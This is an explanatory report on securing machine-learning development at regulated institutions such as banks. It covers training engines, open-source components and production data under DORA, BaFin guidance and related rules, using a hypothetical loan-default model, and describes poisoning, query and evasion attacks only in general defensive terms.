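# Securing AI development in regulated institutions: access to training engines, open-source components and data outside secure environments

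## How a model is built and what each stage exposes

Securing AI development means controlling who can read, change, copy or interrupt the data, software and computing systems an organisation uses to build its models. This matters most for regulated institutions, such as banks, insurers and hospitals, where a public authority supervises the handling of data and systems. They hold records that people had little choice about handing over, and many now use those records to build models that help decide who gets a loan or which patient a doctor sees first. Building such a model involves sensitive data, powerful shared computers and a lot of software written by outsiders. Any of these can leak data or give someone a way to change what the model does.

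### Models, training and calibration

A model, in the sense that matters here, is a program whose predictions depend on numbers that a computer worked out from past cases. Those numbers are its parameters. A very small model of loan default, meaning a borrower's failure to repay, might compute a score like this:

z = −4 + 3 × (share of income going to debt repayments) + 1.2 × (payments missed in the past year)

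The formula p = 1/(1 + e^−z) then turns the score into a probability. A borrower who spends 40% of income on debt and has missed one payment has a score of z = −1.6, which gives a default probability of about 17%. The parameters are −4, 3 and 1.2. Real credit models use many more facts about the borrower. A neural network, which chains layers of simple calculations, can have millions of parameters, but those parameters play the same role.

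Training finds the values of a model's parameters. The computer starts from provisional values, then repeatedly compares the model's predictions with what past borrowers did and adjusts the values to reduce the error. Before training starts, a data scientist has to choose some settings, called hyperparameters, such as the size of each adjustment or the number of layers in a network. Data scientists usually find good settings by training a separate model for each combination and comparing the results on records not used in training. The software, computing capacity and accounts used for this work make up the training engine.

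Banks often call a training engine a calibration engine. The term comes from older risk models. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Dupont, Fliche and Yang, 2020), written for the French supervisor of banks and insurers, points out that those models calibrate their parameters against data much as a machine-learning model trains. The European Banking Authority (EBA) uses "PD calibration" (PD stands for probability of default) more narrowly, for the step that brings estimates into line with the long-run average default rate. Readers of a bank's rules should check which meaning of "calibration" is intended, because a rule for the narrow step can leave the rest of training uncovered.

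### The four gaps

*Risk Control of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, an October 2022 white paper from the French AI organisation Hub France IA, seems to use the broad meaning. AI, model-risk and audit specialists from BNP Paribas, La Banque Postale and Société Générale wrote it with Hub France IA staff. In a short passage on data protection, they warned that the way institutions develop and deploy AI can leave security gaps at every level. They named four: "access to models, access to calibration engines, use of external or open components" and the exposure of assets outside a secure environment.

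The list ends in "etc.", so the group did not present it as complete. It did not define the four terms either, and the only instruction that follows is that modelling and deployment must comply with the institution's information-security policy, its binding internal rules covering matters such as access, change and suppliers. The group kept this part short because it concentrated on risks that AI creates or makes worse, and regarded information security as something a company usually handles as a whole. It relied on expert opinion and was not responding to any particular regulation. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) was still a proposal at the time. The passage is therefore good evidence of what experienced people in three large banks thought could go wrong, but not of how often it does.

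Access to models covers anyone who can copy, replace or query one. Access to the training engine covers the people and programs that can start a training run or change how it works. External or open components are packages (units of reusable software), ready-made models and datasets that come from outside the institution. A secure environment is a set of systems in which the institution controls identity, network traffic, storage and logging to the level its data requires. The fourth gap exists whenever something valuable is outside such an environment.

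### One model from collection to withdrawal

A hypothetical bank retrains its loan-default model every quarter on two million customer records. Its data scientists write code in Python and download packages from public repositories. They share a training engine with the fraud and marketing teams, part of which runs on a cloud provider's machines.

Each quarter starts with collection, when data engineers copy incomes, account histories and repayment records from the bank's main systems and add data from an outside credit bureau, whose methods the bank may not fully know. During preparation, they join and clean these sources, replace names with codes, and label each past loan as repaid or defaulted. The labels need particular care because the model learns to predict them. Hub France IA gives the example of a modelling team that mistakenly picks a column called "Default" when the true outcome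 is in "D_real". Someone who switched the labels on purpose could do the same kind of damage.

The next stage is training. Suppose the bank splits its records 70/15/15, which the working group describes as typical. The engine then learns from 1.4 million records, compares candidate models on 300,000 and keeps the last 300,000 for a final test. If the data scientists try 200 combinations of hyperparameters, the engine fits 200 models. Each run has to read customer data and write a model file, which holds the stored parameters and any code needed to load them. The engine does this through a service account, a software identity with its own permissions. Anyone who takes over that account can probably read the records and replace the model.

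At validation, someone who did not build the model tests it. At release, the bank moves the approved file into the model registry, the controlled store of model versions, and from there into the lending system. Engineers sometimes rewrite the model in another programming language during release, so the bank needs to check that the program in production matches the one the validators approved. Once the model is in use, loan officers send it applicants' details and receive scores.

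Retraining repeats the cycle, but in lending the new data is incomplete. The bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, so rejected applicants commonly drop out of the next training set. Hub France IA treats this as a source of bias, but it also matters for security. Tampering that makes the model reject good borrowers is harder to detect than tampering that makes it approve bad loans, because defaults eventually show, whereas rejected borrowers leave few repayment records. The quarterly schedule leaves time for a person to examine each version. The working group saw a higher risk of manipulation in systems that relearn continuously, which suit fast-changing problems such as fraud.

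Withdrawal is easy to neglect because the model no longer does anything. Its files, training data and accounts may all outlive it.

| Stage | Assets present | Who can reach them | What could be disclosed | What could be altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Raw customer records, credit-bureau data, database passwords | Data engineers, database administrators, data vendors (their own data) | Names, incomes, account histories | Individual records; the choice of customers in the extract |
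| Preparation | Joined and labelled dataset, key linking codes to names, preparation scripts | Data engineers, data scientists | The whole dataset in one place; customers' identities, through the key | Default labels, definitions of inputs, scripts |
| Training | Training records, code, packages, service accounts, candidate model files | Data scientists, engine administrators, the cloud provider; other teams if the engine does not separate them; package authors, through their code | Records, passwords, model files | Data, code, hyperparameters, parameters, the queue of jobs |
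| Validation | Test records, candidate models, performance reports | Validators, data scientists | Test records; details of the model, through repeated queries | Test records, reported results, pass marks |
| Release | Approved model file, registry, deployment scripts, approval record | Machine-learning engineers, platform administrators, release service accounts | Parameters and code in the model file | The file on its way from approval to production; version labels |
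| Use | Running model, applicants' details, scores, logs | Loan officers, connected applications, platform administrators; applicants, through what they declare | Applicants' details; facts about the model or its training data, through many queries | Inputs, scores, the cut-off for refusing a loan |
| Retraining | New repayment records, earlier versions, monitoring results, scheduled jobs | Everyone with access at the training stage; anyone who can edit the schedule | Everything at risk in training, again each quarter | The next model, through new records; the baseline for comparison |
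| Withdrawal | Old model files, archived datasets, backups, unused accounts | Storage administrators, the cloud provider, former team members who kept their access | Old customer records and models | Archives that auditors need; the live system, if someone restores an old version |

The table shows what is possible at each stage but not how likely it is. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a framework for building security into every stage of machine learning, also assigns threats to stages. It places corrupted datasets and untrustworthy ready-made models at the planning stage, attempts to copy a model or extract facts about its training data at development, and misleading inputs at deployment. At the monitoring stage, it includes an adversary who shifts the incoming data so slowly that the change passes for ordinary drift. The paper's worked example is a system that detects pedestrians,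 so the mapping extends to a lender by analogy, but none of these threats depends on the data being images.

Training has more entries in the table than any other stage. It puts customer data, outside code and several teams' accounts on the same machines, which may be why the French group listed the training engine separately.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists sort harm to a system under three headings, and Dupont and colleagues apply the same ones to machine learning.

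Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read something. The bank loses confidentiality if someone takes a copy of the two million records away on a laptop, or if a rival lender gets the model file.

Integrity means that data, code and models stay as authorised people left them. Suppose someone changes the parameter for missed payments in the small model above from 1.2 to 0. The borrower's predicted default probability falls from 17% to just under 6%. If the bank refuses loans when this probability is above 10%, it now lends to this person, and no error message appears.

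Availability means that a system works when people need it. If the training engine fails in the last week of the quarter, the bank has to keep using an ageing model. If the scoring service fails, lending slows or stops.

Sources use slightly different terms for these attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, uses "privacy" rather than "confidentiality" and defines an availability attack as one that disrupts timely and reliable access to a system. For Dupont and colleagues, availability attacks also include corrupting training data so that a model denies loans to one group of people, apparently because the loan becomes unavailable. On the NIST definitions, that case fits better under integrity, since the service still answers promptly but gives the wrong answer. A bank that files such an incident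 under availability may send it to the people who restart servers, who would find nothing wrong with them.

### Who could do the damage

A careless employee can expose data without meaning any harm. Hub France IA describes a common case in which graduates who learned to work on public cloud services have not been told why a bank's data cannot go there. In the example, a new data scientist uploads a sample of customer records to a personal cloud account because the processors are faster, which takes the records out of the secure environment just as theft would.

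A malicious insider also has legitimate access but intends to misuse it. An engineer with a stake in a loan brokerage might relabel that brokerage's defaulted loans as repaid, so that the next model favours its customers. Password checks don't prevent this, because the engineer logs in with their own account.

Outside intruders start with no permissions. They can steal some, and an intruder who logs in with a data scientist's password will at first look like that data scientist in the bank's records. They can also use the bank's public services, such as its online loan application.

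In a supplier compromise, the attacker breaks into a company or software project that the bank already trusts, and the bank then installs the harmful component itself. Vassilev and colleagues list control over source code as a possible attacker capability, and they include the code of third-party libraries, which are often open source. If the bank installs a corrupted package, its code runs inside the training engine, potentially with all the permissions of the engine's service account. Reliance on open-source code has grown. In 2020 Dupont and colleagues thought finance was less exposed than other sectors to risks from open-source code, but said the trend was already reversing. By October 2024 the same French working group, in Hub France IA's *A toolbox for managing risks of Artificial Intelligence systems*, wrote that AI development "heavily relies on open-source components" and called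 them a possible route of attack.

These people also differ in how much they know about the system. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and design, and black-box when the attacker has little or none and may only be able to submit inputs and read the answers. The bank's own data scientists are close to the white-box case, while a stranger with the online application form is in the black-box case. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical because they need only the interfaces that ordinary users have.

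### Attacks that exist because a model learns

Hub France IA lists three main types of attack specific to AI:

- In poisoning, the attacker alters training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants.
- In an "oracle" attack, the attacker queries a model a large number of times and analyses the answers to extract information about the model or its training data.
- In evasion, the attacker uses some knowledge of the model to modify an input so that the model gives a different result from the one it would have given.

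In the lending example, the engineer who relabels the brokerage's loans is poisoning the model. Someone who sends it thousands of made-up applicants to learn how it weighs missed payments is running an oracle attack. Such queries can be used for membership inference, which means working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. An applicant who learns which declared figures move the score and adjusts them to get under the cut-off is practising evasion.

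Dupont and colleagues add a case in which someone edits the program itself, for instance by inserting a condition that gives chosen applicants a favourable result. This belongs in a different class, because the same sabotage could happen at a bank whose programmers had written every lending rule by hand. Whether such a bank would also be exposed is a useful test for any weakness. It would be exposed to stolen passwords, unpatched servers, open storage folders and corrupted packages, but not to poisoning, because it has no training data to corrupt. Evasion is less clear-cut. People have always gamed lending rules, but a learned model can also respond to tiny input changes that its designers did not foresee, and hand-written rules rarely fail in that way.

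Published guidance makes much the same distinction. In its 2024 toolbox, Hub France IA notes that ordinary security work protects an AI system as it would any other computer system, and treats attacks on the learning as an additional problem. Vassilev and colleagues cover only this additional problem and leave attacks on the underlying platforms to existing catalogues.

On this test, the four gaps are mostly ordinary weaknesses with unusual consequences. One familiar weakness is overly broad permission to edit a database table. In a reporting system, a false row produces a false line in a report, and correcting the row corrects the next report. In a training set, the same row can influence every parameter, and correcting it does not change a model that has already learned from it. The bank has to find the problem, retrain the model and replace the version in use. The same difficulty applies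 to disclosure, since deleting a customer's record does not remove what a trained model retains of it. Vassilev and colleagues note that a model can reveal information about its training data to people who query it, even if its developers used cryptographic methods to keep that data confidential throughout training.

They also caution that the widely used learning algorithms have no security proofs of the kind that support much of modern cryptography. Many defences against these attacks are used because they appear to work, and a new technique may defeat them. The bank therefore has to rely heavily on ordinary access control. This helps a good deal against poisoning, since the attacker has to reach the training data, but much less against oracle attacks and evasion, where the bank's normal service may provide all the access the attacker needs.

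## Applying the existing information-security policy to modelling

Hub France IA told institutions to make modelling comply with their information-security policy. This is difficult because a typical policy requires staff to use the minimum access they need, and a data scientist may not know whether that covers a half-trained model in a shared folder. Someone has to turn the policy into rules about particular datasets, files and accounts, and needs a list of them first.

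EU finance is the most useful case because its rules on technology risk are binding and detailed. They don't require a separate policy for AI. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) fills in the detail of DORA, and its recitals (explanatory notes) allow financial entities to rely on documents they already have. A bank can probably cover most of what modelling requires by adding an annex to its existing policy.

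### The inventory

Article 8 of DORA requires a financial entity to identify and classify its information assets and its ICT (information and communication technology) assets. The entity must also record how these assets depend on each other and review the classification at least once a year.

Article 4 of the delegated regulation requires the record of each ICT asset to contain a unique identifier, the asset's location, classification and owner, the business functions it supports, its recovery requirements, any exposure to outside networks, and its links to other assets. If a supplier supports the asset, the record must also include the date that support ends. In its 2025 guidance on technology risks when financial companies use AI (*Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen*), BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, includes training datasets, model implementations,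 software libraries and hardware among the things to register.

For the hypothetical bank's loan-default model, the main entries might look like this:

| Asset | Owner | Classification | Details the entry needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training dataset (two million customer records) | Head of retail credit data | Confidentiality high, integrity high, availability medium | Source tables, credit-bureau supply, storage location, holder of the key that links codes to names |
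| Model files | Head of credit modelling | Confidentiality high, integrity high, availability high for the version in use | Training run, dataset version, lending systems that load the file |
| Python packages | Lead platform engineer | Confidentiality low, integrity high, availability medium | Version, repository, jobs that load the package, end of support |
| Training engine | Head of the data platform | The highest level of anything it processes | Teams that share it, cloud provider and region, internet connections |
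| Training service account | A named platform engineer | Same as the engine | Permissions, jobs that use it, date of the last review |

The dataset and the engine deliberately have different owners. The head of the data platform can give someone an account on the engine, but only the owner of the credit data should decide whether that account can read customer records. If one person owns both, the marketing team's jobs could have access to the loan tables without anyone having to ask why.

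A system's classification determines how strict the other duties are. The delegated regulation sets a higher standard for systems that support a critical or important function, roughly one whose failure would materially damage the institution's finances, services or legal compliance. Those systems need automated vulnerability scans at least weekly and an update of access rights at least every six months. For other systems, access rights need updating only once a year, and the institution sets the frequency of scans according to risk.

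Lending would normally qualify as a critical function. The training engine is easier to misclassify, because a bank may register it as a development tool that supports no critical function, even though it produces the model that lending relies on. If the bank then retrained the model quarterly but checked access rights only once a year, it could release four models before anyone reviewed who could change them.

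The law has no specific rule for classifying a model file. A model can reveal something about its training data, so a cautious bank would give the file the same classification as that data until someone shows that a lower one is safe.

The links between assets are tedious to record and useful mainly after something goes wrong. If the bank finds that a table of repayment histories was wrong from March to May, it needs to know which models were trained on that table. BaFin similarly reasons that documenting assets lets the institution trace where training data came from, where it is stored at each stage and who is responsible for it.

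### How BaFin applies DORA to AI

DORA has applied directly in Germany since 17 January 2025. The Bundesbank's *BAIT / DORA Supervisory requirements for IT and digital operational resilience* notes that BaFin repealed its own IT circulars for insurers, asset managers and payment institutions to avoid regulating these firms twice. A German insurer whose security policy still cites the old circular therefore needs to update the policy before applying it to AI.

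BaFin published its AI guidance on 18 December 2025, after talking to financial companies. The guidance starts from the EU AI Act, which defines an AI system as, among other things, a "machine-based system". BaFin takes that to mean hardware and software, so AI systems fall within the network and information systems that DORA already regulates. BaFin describes an AI system as a combination of ICT assets and infrastructure that implements a complex mathematical model. The model itself is software and therefore also counts as an ICT asset.

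Once a model counts as software, a modelling team can't claim exemption from the rules on software changes, inventory, access rights and vulnerability scans.

BaFin describes the guidance as non-binding help that sets no supervisory expectations and is not a binding interpretation of DORA. It doesn't cover the smaller firms that fall under DORA's simplified framework. It also leaves out the mathematical method, including the data used, and how that method is developed and validated, so a bank could follow the guidance fully and still have a model that predicts default badly.

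BaFin says that DORA protects the integrity of data but has no rules on other aspects of data quality, such as completeness or representativeness. On that reading, deliberately changing default labels is a DORA problem, but picking the wrong label column by mistake may not be. The distinction seems less sharp in DORA itself, because Article 9 also requires protection against poor administration and human error in data management. A bank would be wise to treat a wrong label column as a security matter until it knows how it happened.

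Some commentators make the guidance sound stricter than it is. Baker Tilly's *ICT risks when using AI* describes it as a signal that "the era of unregulated experimentation is over". Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026) says AI systems "must be fully embedded" in existing frameworks, although it also calls the guidance non-binding. PayTechLaw's *AI in the financial sector* stays closer to the original and stresses that the guidance is expressly non-binding.

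AI systems belong in the existing risk framework, as Jones Day says, but that obligation comes from DORA rather than from BaFin's guidance. BaFin generally uses "müssen" (must) to restate the law and phrases such as "es empfiehlt sich" (it is advisable) to make suggestions. For example, an institution must protect its networks, but it can adapt the suggested practice of encrypting and signing model files. An auditor who finds a weakness should cite the relevant article of the law, because a finding based only on the guidance is easy to dispute.

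### From articles to working rules

The table below matches the main duties to their articles. The last column restates each duty for the hypothetical bank and does not reproduce legal wording.

| Duty | DORA | Delegated regulation | Rule for the loan-default team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Art. 8 | Arts. 4–5 | Do not train on a dataset or package that has no entry in the register |
| Separate environments | Art. 9 | Art. 8 | Keep experiments away from the lending system's accounts, data and connections |
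| Development and testing | Art. 9 | Arts. 15–16 | Review and test training code like any other software |
| Change | Art. 9(4)(e) | Art. 17 | Get approval for a retrained model from someone who neither requested nor built it, and keep a version to fall back on |
| Access | Art. 9(4)(c)–(d) | Arts. 20–21 | Give each person and program its own identity, and withdraw rights when the work ends |
| Vulnerabilities and patches | Art. 9(4)(f) | Art. 10 | Scan the engine weekly and track every open-source library in use |
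| Logging and detection | Art. 10 | Art. 12 | Log access, changes and system activity, and protect the logs from tampering |
| Suppliers | Arts. 28–30 | Art. 11(2)(k) | Put security duties in the contract and check that the provider fulfils them |

The bank's own rule should require a security test of each open-source package before it enters the training engine. Article 16 of the delegated regulation requires institutions to analyse and test open-source code, where feasible, before they deploy it in production. It also requires security tests of software packages no later than the integration phase, when developers combine the parts of a system. This timing is reasonable for ordinary software, because a package does most of its harm once the system is live. In modelling, however, a malicious package can read two million customer records during the first training run, months before anything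 reaches production.

#### Models built outside the IT department

Data scientists often work for the credit, marketing or fraud department rather than IT. Article 16(9) of the delegated regulation extends the rules on acquiring, developing and maintaining systems to those that "users outside the ICT function" develop or manage, "using a risk-based approach". A marketing analyst's model of which customers open emails can have lighter controls than the loan-default model, but it can't be exempt simply because an analyst built it.

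BaFin is a little stricter in tone, suggesting that where development outside the IT function is strictly necessary, it follows the same processes as development inside. BaFin also notes that AI coding assistants can now enable business departments to build complex applications themselves. This makes Article 16(9) more important than it was when the tools these departments built were mostly spreadsheets. In 2022, Hub France IA raised a related concern about models from outside suppliers and from teams "traditionally far from modelling", though it thought banks' long experience of model development made some modelling errors less common.

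Finding these models is probably harder than regulating them. A bank can look for scheduled jobs that read customer tables, large exports to analysts' machines, and bills for cloud processors that the IT department didn't order.

#### Suppliers

Under Article 28 of DORA, a financial entity remains fully responsible for its obligations when it uses an outside technology provider. Before signing a contract, it must assess the risks and check that the provider is suitable. It must also keep a register of all its contracts for technology services.

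Article 30 sets the minimum content of those contracts. They must state where the provider will process and store data, how it will protect the data, and how the institution gets the data back if the provider fails or the contract ends. The provider must also help when an incident affects its service. Contracts that support a critical or important function must also include precise performance targets, tested contingency plans, an exit strategy and rights of access, inspection and audit.

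These terms were not designed for training engines, so the bank has to make them specific. BaFin suggests that the bank ask before signing how it could export its models, training data and metadata, and says the bank should periodically store copies outside the provider's control. The risk assessment should consider changes the provider makes to a model, such as retraining it, and the possibility that data leaks to the provider itself. BaFin lists graphics processor (GPU) farms as possible subcontractors and wants audit rights to cover training environments. If the cloud provider rents extra processors from another company at the end of each quarter, the bank needs to know which company and where its machines are.

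None of this helps much with a free Python package, because the volunteers who maintain it have no contract with the bank and don't have to let it audit them. For open-source components, the bank has to rely on its own tracking and testing.

#### The three lines of defence

Article 6 of DORA requires all but the smallest entities to assign oversight of ICT risk to a sufficiently independent control function. Financial entities must also keep risk management, control and internal audit separate, under either the three lines of defence model or another internal model. The first line is the people who run an activity and own its risks. The second is an independent risk function that sets standards and challenges the first, and the third is internal audit, which checks both. The board, or "management body", bears ultimate responsibility for ICT risk.

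At the hypothetical bank, the data scientists and platform engineers are in the first line. The second line includes model validators, who examine the statistics, and ICT risk specialists, who examine systems and accounts. Both second-line teams can easily miss the same weakness. The validators may assume that ICT risk has checked who can edit the default labels, while the ICT risk specialists may see a database permission without knowing that those labels determine what the model learns. The simplest remedy is to make one of the two teams responsible for that check.

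According to BaFin, institutions introducing an AI system commonly involve the ICT risk function, other control functions and internal audit, to a degree that depends on how critical the system is. Internal auditors have to be careful about helping to design the access rules, because they would later be auditing their own work.

### Production data in a development system

Security policies usually keep production data (data from live systems) out of development systems, which have more users, looser permissions and a lot of unfinished code. But a loan-default model has to learn from what real borrowers did. Modelling teams often resolve this conflict with an informal, unwritten exemption.

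Article 16(5) of the delegated regulation requires an institution's procedures to provide that "non-production environments only store anonymised, pseudonymised, or randomised production data". The institution must also protect the integrity and confidentiality of the data in those environments. As an exception, Article 16(6) allows them to store production data "only for specific testing occasions, for limited periods of time". The institution must get the relevant function's approval for each occasion and report it to the ICT risk management function.

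The exception covers testing but does not mention training. A generous reader might apply it to the 600,000 records the bank sets aside for comparing and testing models, but hardly to the 1.4 million it trains on every quarter.

However, the main rule permits pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and the key is kept separately. The hypothetical bank's records are already in this form after preparation, and real incomes and repayment histories can stay in the dataset. The rule therefore causes fewer problems for a table of loans than for scanned payslips, call notes or fraud models that compare names and addresses.

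There are three ways to deal with what remains.

#### Masked data

Masking techniques have very different effects on a model. Replacing names with codes doesn't harm the loan-default model, because a name shouldn't affect the prediction. Randomising values, however, can ruin the model. Suppose a tool shuffles the column for the share of income that goes to debt repayments. The column still contains the same numbers, so its average doesn't change, but a borrower's number no longer has any connection with whether that borrower repaid. Training would push the parameter for that column from 3 towards 0.

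Shuffled data is still useful for checking that code runs. Much of the modelling can be done with coded data, but coded data is not anonymous. A colleague who knows someone's salary, postcode and mortgage date may be able to find that person's row, and EU data-protection law still treats the records as personal data.

#### A modelling environment protected like production

Article 16(5) restricts only non-production environments, so the bank could run training in an environment that it manages as production. Neither DORA nor the delegated regulation defines "production". A quarterly job that runs approved code on live data and produces the bank's lending model could reasonably count as production, but a supervisor could disagree, so the bank should record its reasoning.

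The environment needs production-level access rights, scans, logging and change control, not just a new label. Article 8 still requires institutions to keep development and testing separate from production. In practice, this requires two areas. In the first, data scientists write and debug code using coded or artificial records. In the second, a service account runs the approved code on the full dataset and returns only the model and its performance figures.

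Article 6 of the delegated regulation offers some support for this design. Ordinary training needs to compute on unencrypted data. Where an institution can't encrypt data in use, Article 6 requires it to process the data in "a separated and protected environment" or take equivalent measures. BaFin also considers a secure and isolated environment essential for experimental development and testing.

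The burden falls mainly on the data scientists, who can't open the table when a run fails because of one strange record. If the bank has no quick way to investigate such failures, people will start asking for copies of the data or moving it to unapproved cloud accounts.

#### A time-limited exception

The exception in Article 16(6) suits cases where a fault appears only with real records. For example, a validator might need 5,000 original loan applications for ten working days to find out why the program misreads certain incomes. The record of the exception should identify the data, the purpose, the location, the people with access and the end date. The law requires approval by "the relevant function", which could be a department. It is better to name a person, who then has to answer for the decision and confirm that the data has been deleted.

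Temporary exceptions to the policy are a poor basis for routine training. If each quarterly run needed a three-week exception, production data would sit in the development system for 12 weeks a year, and approval would soon become a formality.

Many banks have an internal rule stricter than Article 16, such as a ban on any customer data in development, coded or not. A bank can make exceptions to its own rule, but not to the regulation. Article 2 requires it to record exceptions to its security policies and to have measures that keep it resilient despite them. Article 3 requires it to list the remaining risks it has accepted, justify each one and review them at least once a year.

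The best standard setup for the loan-default model is pseudonymised data in a production-grade environment. Pseudonymisation limits the harm if a record leaks, and the environment makes a leak less likely. Exceptions can then be rare enough for someone to review each one properly.

### Rules outside EU finance

The United States divides the subject differently. The federal banking agencies' Interagency Guidelines Establishing Information Security Standards require a written security programme for customer information, with board approval and contractual duties for service providers. They apply wherever the bank keeps the information, including in a training dataset. Model quality comes under separate guidance. The standard reference has been SR 11-7, issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency in 2011, which calls for independent validation and an inventory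 of models. The Comptroller's office began adjusting its approach in October 2025 with a clarification for community banks, so a bank should check its supervisor's current list of guidance before basing a policy on SR 11-7.

The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 sets out principles for managing model risk. It took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use internal models for their capital requirements. The first principle covers identifying models and classifying them by risk. A UK bank can use the model inventory this produces as the core of its security inventory, but has to add the datasets, packages and accounts.

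Singapore comes closest to the EU on production data. The Monetary Authority of Singapore's 2021 Technology Risk Management Guidelines restrict the use of sensitive production data in non-production systems. They allow it in exceptional situations with senior management's approval, and call for masking where possible. This exception isn't limited to testing, as the EU's is, so a bank can more easily apply it to model training. In November 2025 the authority consulted on AI risk management guidelines that included an inventory of AI uses.

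The European Health Data Space Regulation of 2025 explicitly lists the training of algorithms among the permitted secondary uses of health records. Training must take place in a secure processing environment, and users may download only non-personal data. Most of these provisions apply from March 2029. A hospital preparing for them would end up with an environment close to the production-grade one described for the bank, but with a firmer legal basis.

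### Whether AI needs controls of its own

One view is that existing IT rules are enough, provided they also apply to the modelling team. BaFin supports this view, concluding that DORA's requirements are sufficient to set up an effective framework for managing the ICT risks of AI. Hub France IA took a related position in 2022. It saw no shared framework for the risks of AI as a whole, but noted that AI development relies on more mature frameworks for data management, cybersecurity and model risk.

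A good practical reason for applying the existing policy is that a bank writing a new AI policy may spend a year on definitions while shared passwords, outdated packages and forgotten accounts remain.

The opposing view is that general rules miss attacks that work through learning. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with US and other partners in 2023, on the premise that AI systems have new kinds of vulnerability as well as the ordinary ones. ETSI, a European standards body, has since issued baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, first as the specification TS 104 223 and then as the European standard EN 304 223. In 2024 NIST extended its secure software development framework with SP 800-218A, which covers generative AI and other very capable general-purpose models. Its additions include confirming the integrity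 of training data before use.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act also requires high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, to have suitable protection against attacks such as data poisoning. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied this requirement from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it for such systems, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Compliance teams should take the date from the current consolidated text rather than an older project plan.

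The two views differ less than they seem to, and BaFin arguably holds both. Its guidance finds DORA sufficient but also suggests simulated poisoning attacks, monitoring for unexpected patterns of decisions, and checks for hidden manipulation in models and training data. In a passage on outside providers, BaFin says institutions should check whether they need additional AI-specific measures. DORA can accommodate all of this because it requires institutions to identify and treat threats, but a risk manager who has never heard of data poisoning won't learn from DORA to look for it.

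The general change rule in Article 17 of the delegated regulation covers changes to "software, hardware, firmware components, systems, or security parameters", but not new training records. An independent person has to approve a programmer's edit to the lending code. Adding 20,000 false repayment records through the normal data feed may change the next model far more than such an edit, but Article 17 applies only when the bank replaces the old model with the new one. By then, the approver sees a model that passes its tests, possibly on records from the same feed.

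Access rules are similarly weak against oracle attacks, because each request may comply with the policy even if a loan officer asks for 50,000 scores in a weekend.

It is therefore better to apply the ordinary rules without exemptions and add a short list of controls for the risks they miss. For the hypothetical bank, the list would include approval of changes to labels and data sources, a comparison of each quarter's records with the previous quarter's, limits on the number of queries, and a decision about what happens to a model when the bank has to delete some of the data it was trained on. Each control needs an owner in the first line and someone in the second line who understands it well enough to object.

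## Controlling who can use the training engine

The hypothetical bank's annex requires each person and program to have its own identity, which is probably the hardest of its rules to apply to the training engine. The engine runs code that its users write, so anyone who can start a training job can usually do whatever the job's account can do. If everyone's jobs run under one powerful account, permissions on each dataset do little to restrict access.

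### What the engine consists of

A data scientist usually starts in a notebook, a web page where they type code, run it a few lines at a time on one of the bank's servers and see the results. When the code is ready for the full dataset, they submit it as a job. The job scheduler puts the job in a queue and assigns it to a computing node, a machine with the processors and memory the job needs. The node is connected to the storage that holds the records and model files. An experiment tracker records the hyperparameters, the error rates and often the model file, so that the data scientist can compare 200 candidate models later.

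Besides the service account that a job uses, the scheduler needs one to start programs on the nodes.

Alps, a Swiss public research supercomputer with 10,752 GPUs, has the same parts on a much larger scale. *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX* (Schuppli, Mujkanovic and colleagues, 2025) explains that Alps users describe the software they need in a short file and send the job to a scheduler, which can spread it over dozens of nodes. Powerful machines also attract other uses, and the centre that runs Alps has come across attempts to run a program that solves captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots.

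### Why submitting a job means running code

A scheduler can check who submitted a job and how many processors it may use, but it cannot reliably check what the program is for. Ray, a popular open-source framework for spreading Python programs over many machines, treats "a tuning experiment, a rootkit install, or an S3 bucket inspection" alike, according to its *Security* page. (A rootkit hides an intruder's control of a machine, and an S3 bucket is a storage folder in Amazon's cloud.) Anyone who can reach the service that accepts jobs can run any code on the cluster of machines that Ray manages.

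Reviewing a submitted script before running it gives limited protection, because the script can call a package that contains the harmful code. Ray also sends Python objects between machines in a format that can run code when loaded, so a request that looks like data may run code too.

The main exception is a job whose code the submitter can't change. For the quarterly retraining, the bank could let a data scientist choose the date range and start the job, while the engine fetches reviewed code from a protected store. Exploratory work can't be run this way because it involves writing new code.

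Once the code is running, it has all the permissions of its service account, including those over datasets and model files, so whoever wrote it doesn't need to steal a password. On a cloud machine, the code can often get credentials from the metadata service, an internal address that supplies keys to programs on that machine.

### How a shared account turns 80 permissions into 480

Suppose the bank has 40 data scientists and 12 datasets, and each data scientist is entitled to use 2 of them, which makes 40 × 2 = 80 permitted person-dataset pairs. If the engine runs every job under one service account that can read all 12 datasets, every data scientist can use all 12. That makes 40 × 12 = 480 pairs, 400 of which nobody approved. The six-monthly review of access rights may miss those 400, because the register lists only the 80 pairs that people's own accounts can read.

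Per-job identities solve this. When a data scientist submits a job, the scheduler looks up that person's entitlements and gives the job an identity with no more than those, which brings the total back to 80. It is better still to make each job name the dataset it needs, so that a loan-default job can read the loan records but not the fraud records, even if the person who submitted it may use both. This also limits what a malicious package can read from inside the job.

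The number can rise again without any change to the register. Suppose ten people can edit the quarterly retraining script, which runs under its own service account, and only three of them are entitled to the loan data. The other seven can get the data by adding a line to the script, so the real total is 87. Two jobs on the same node may also be able to read each other's files or memory if nothing separates them. If all jobs save their results in a common folder, all 40 people can open a sample of loan records left there.

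The service that issues the identities is a risk too, because whoever controls it can give themselves access to all 12 datasets. The bank can't remove this risk entirely, but it can limit that control to very few people.

### Attacks on training infrastructure

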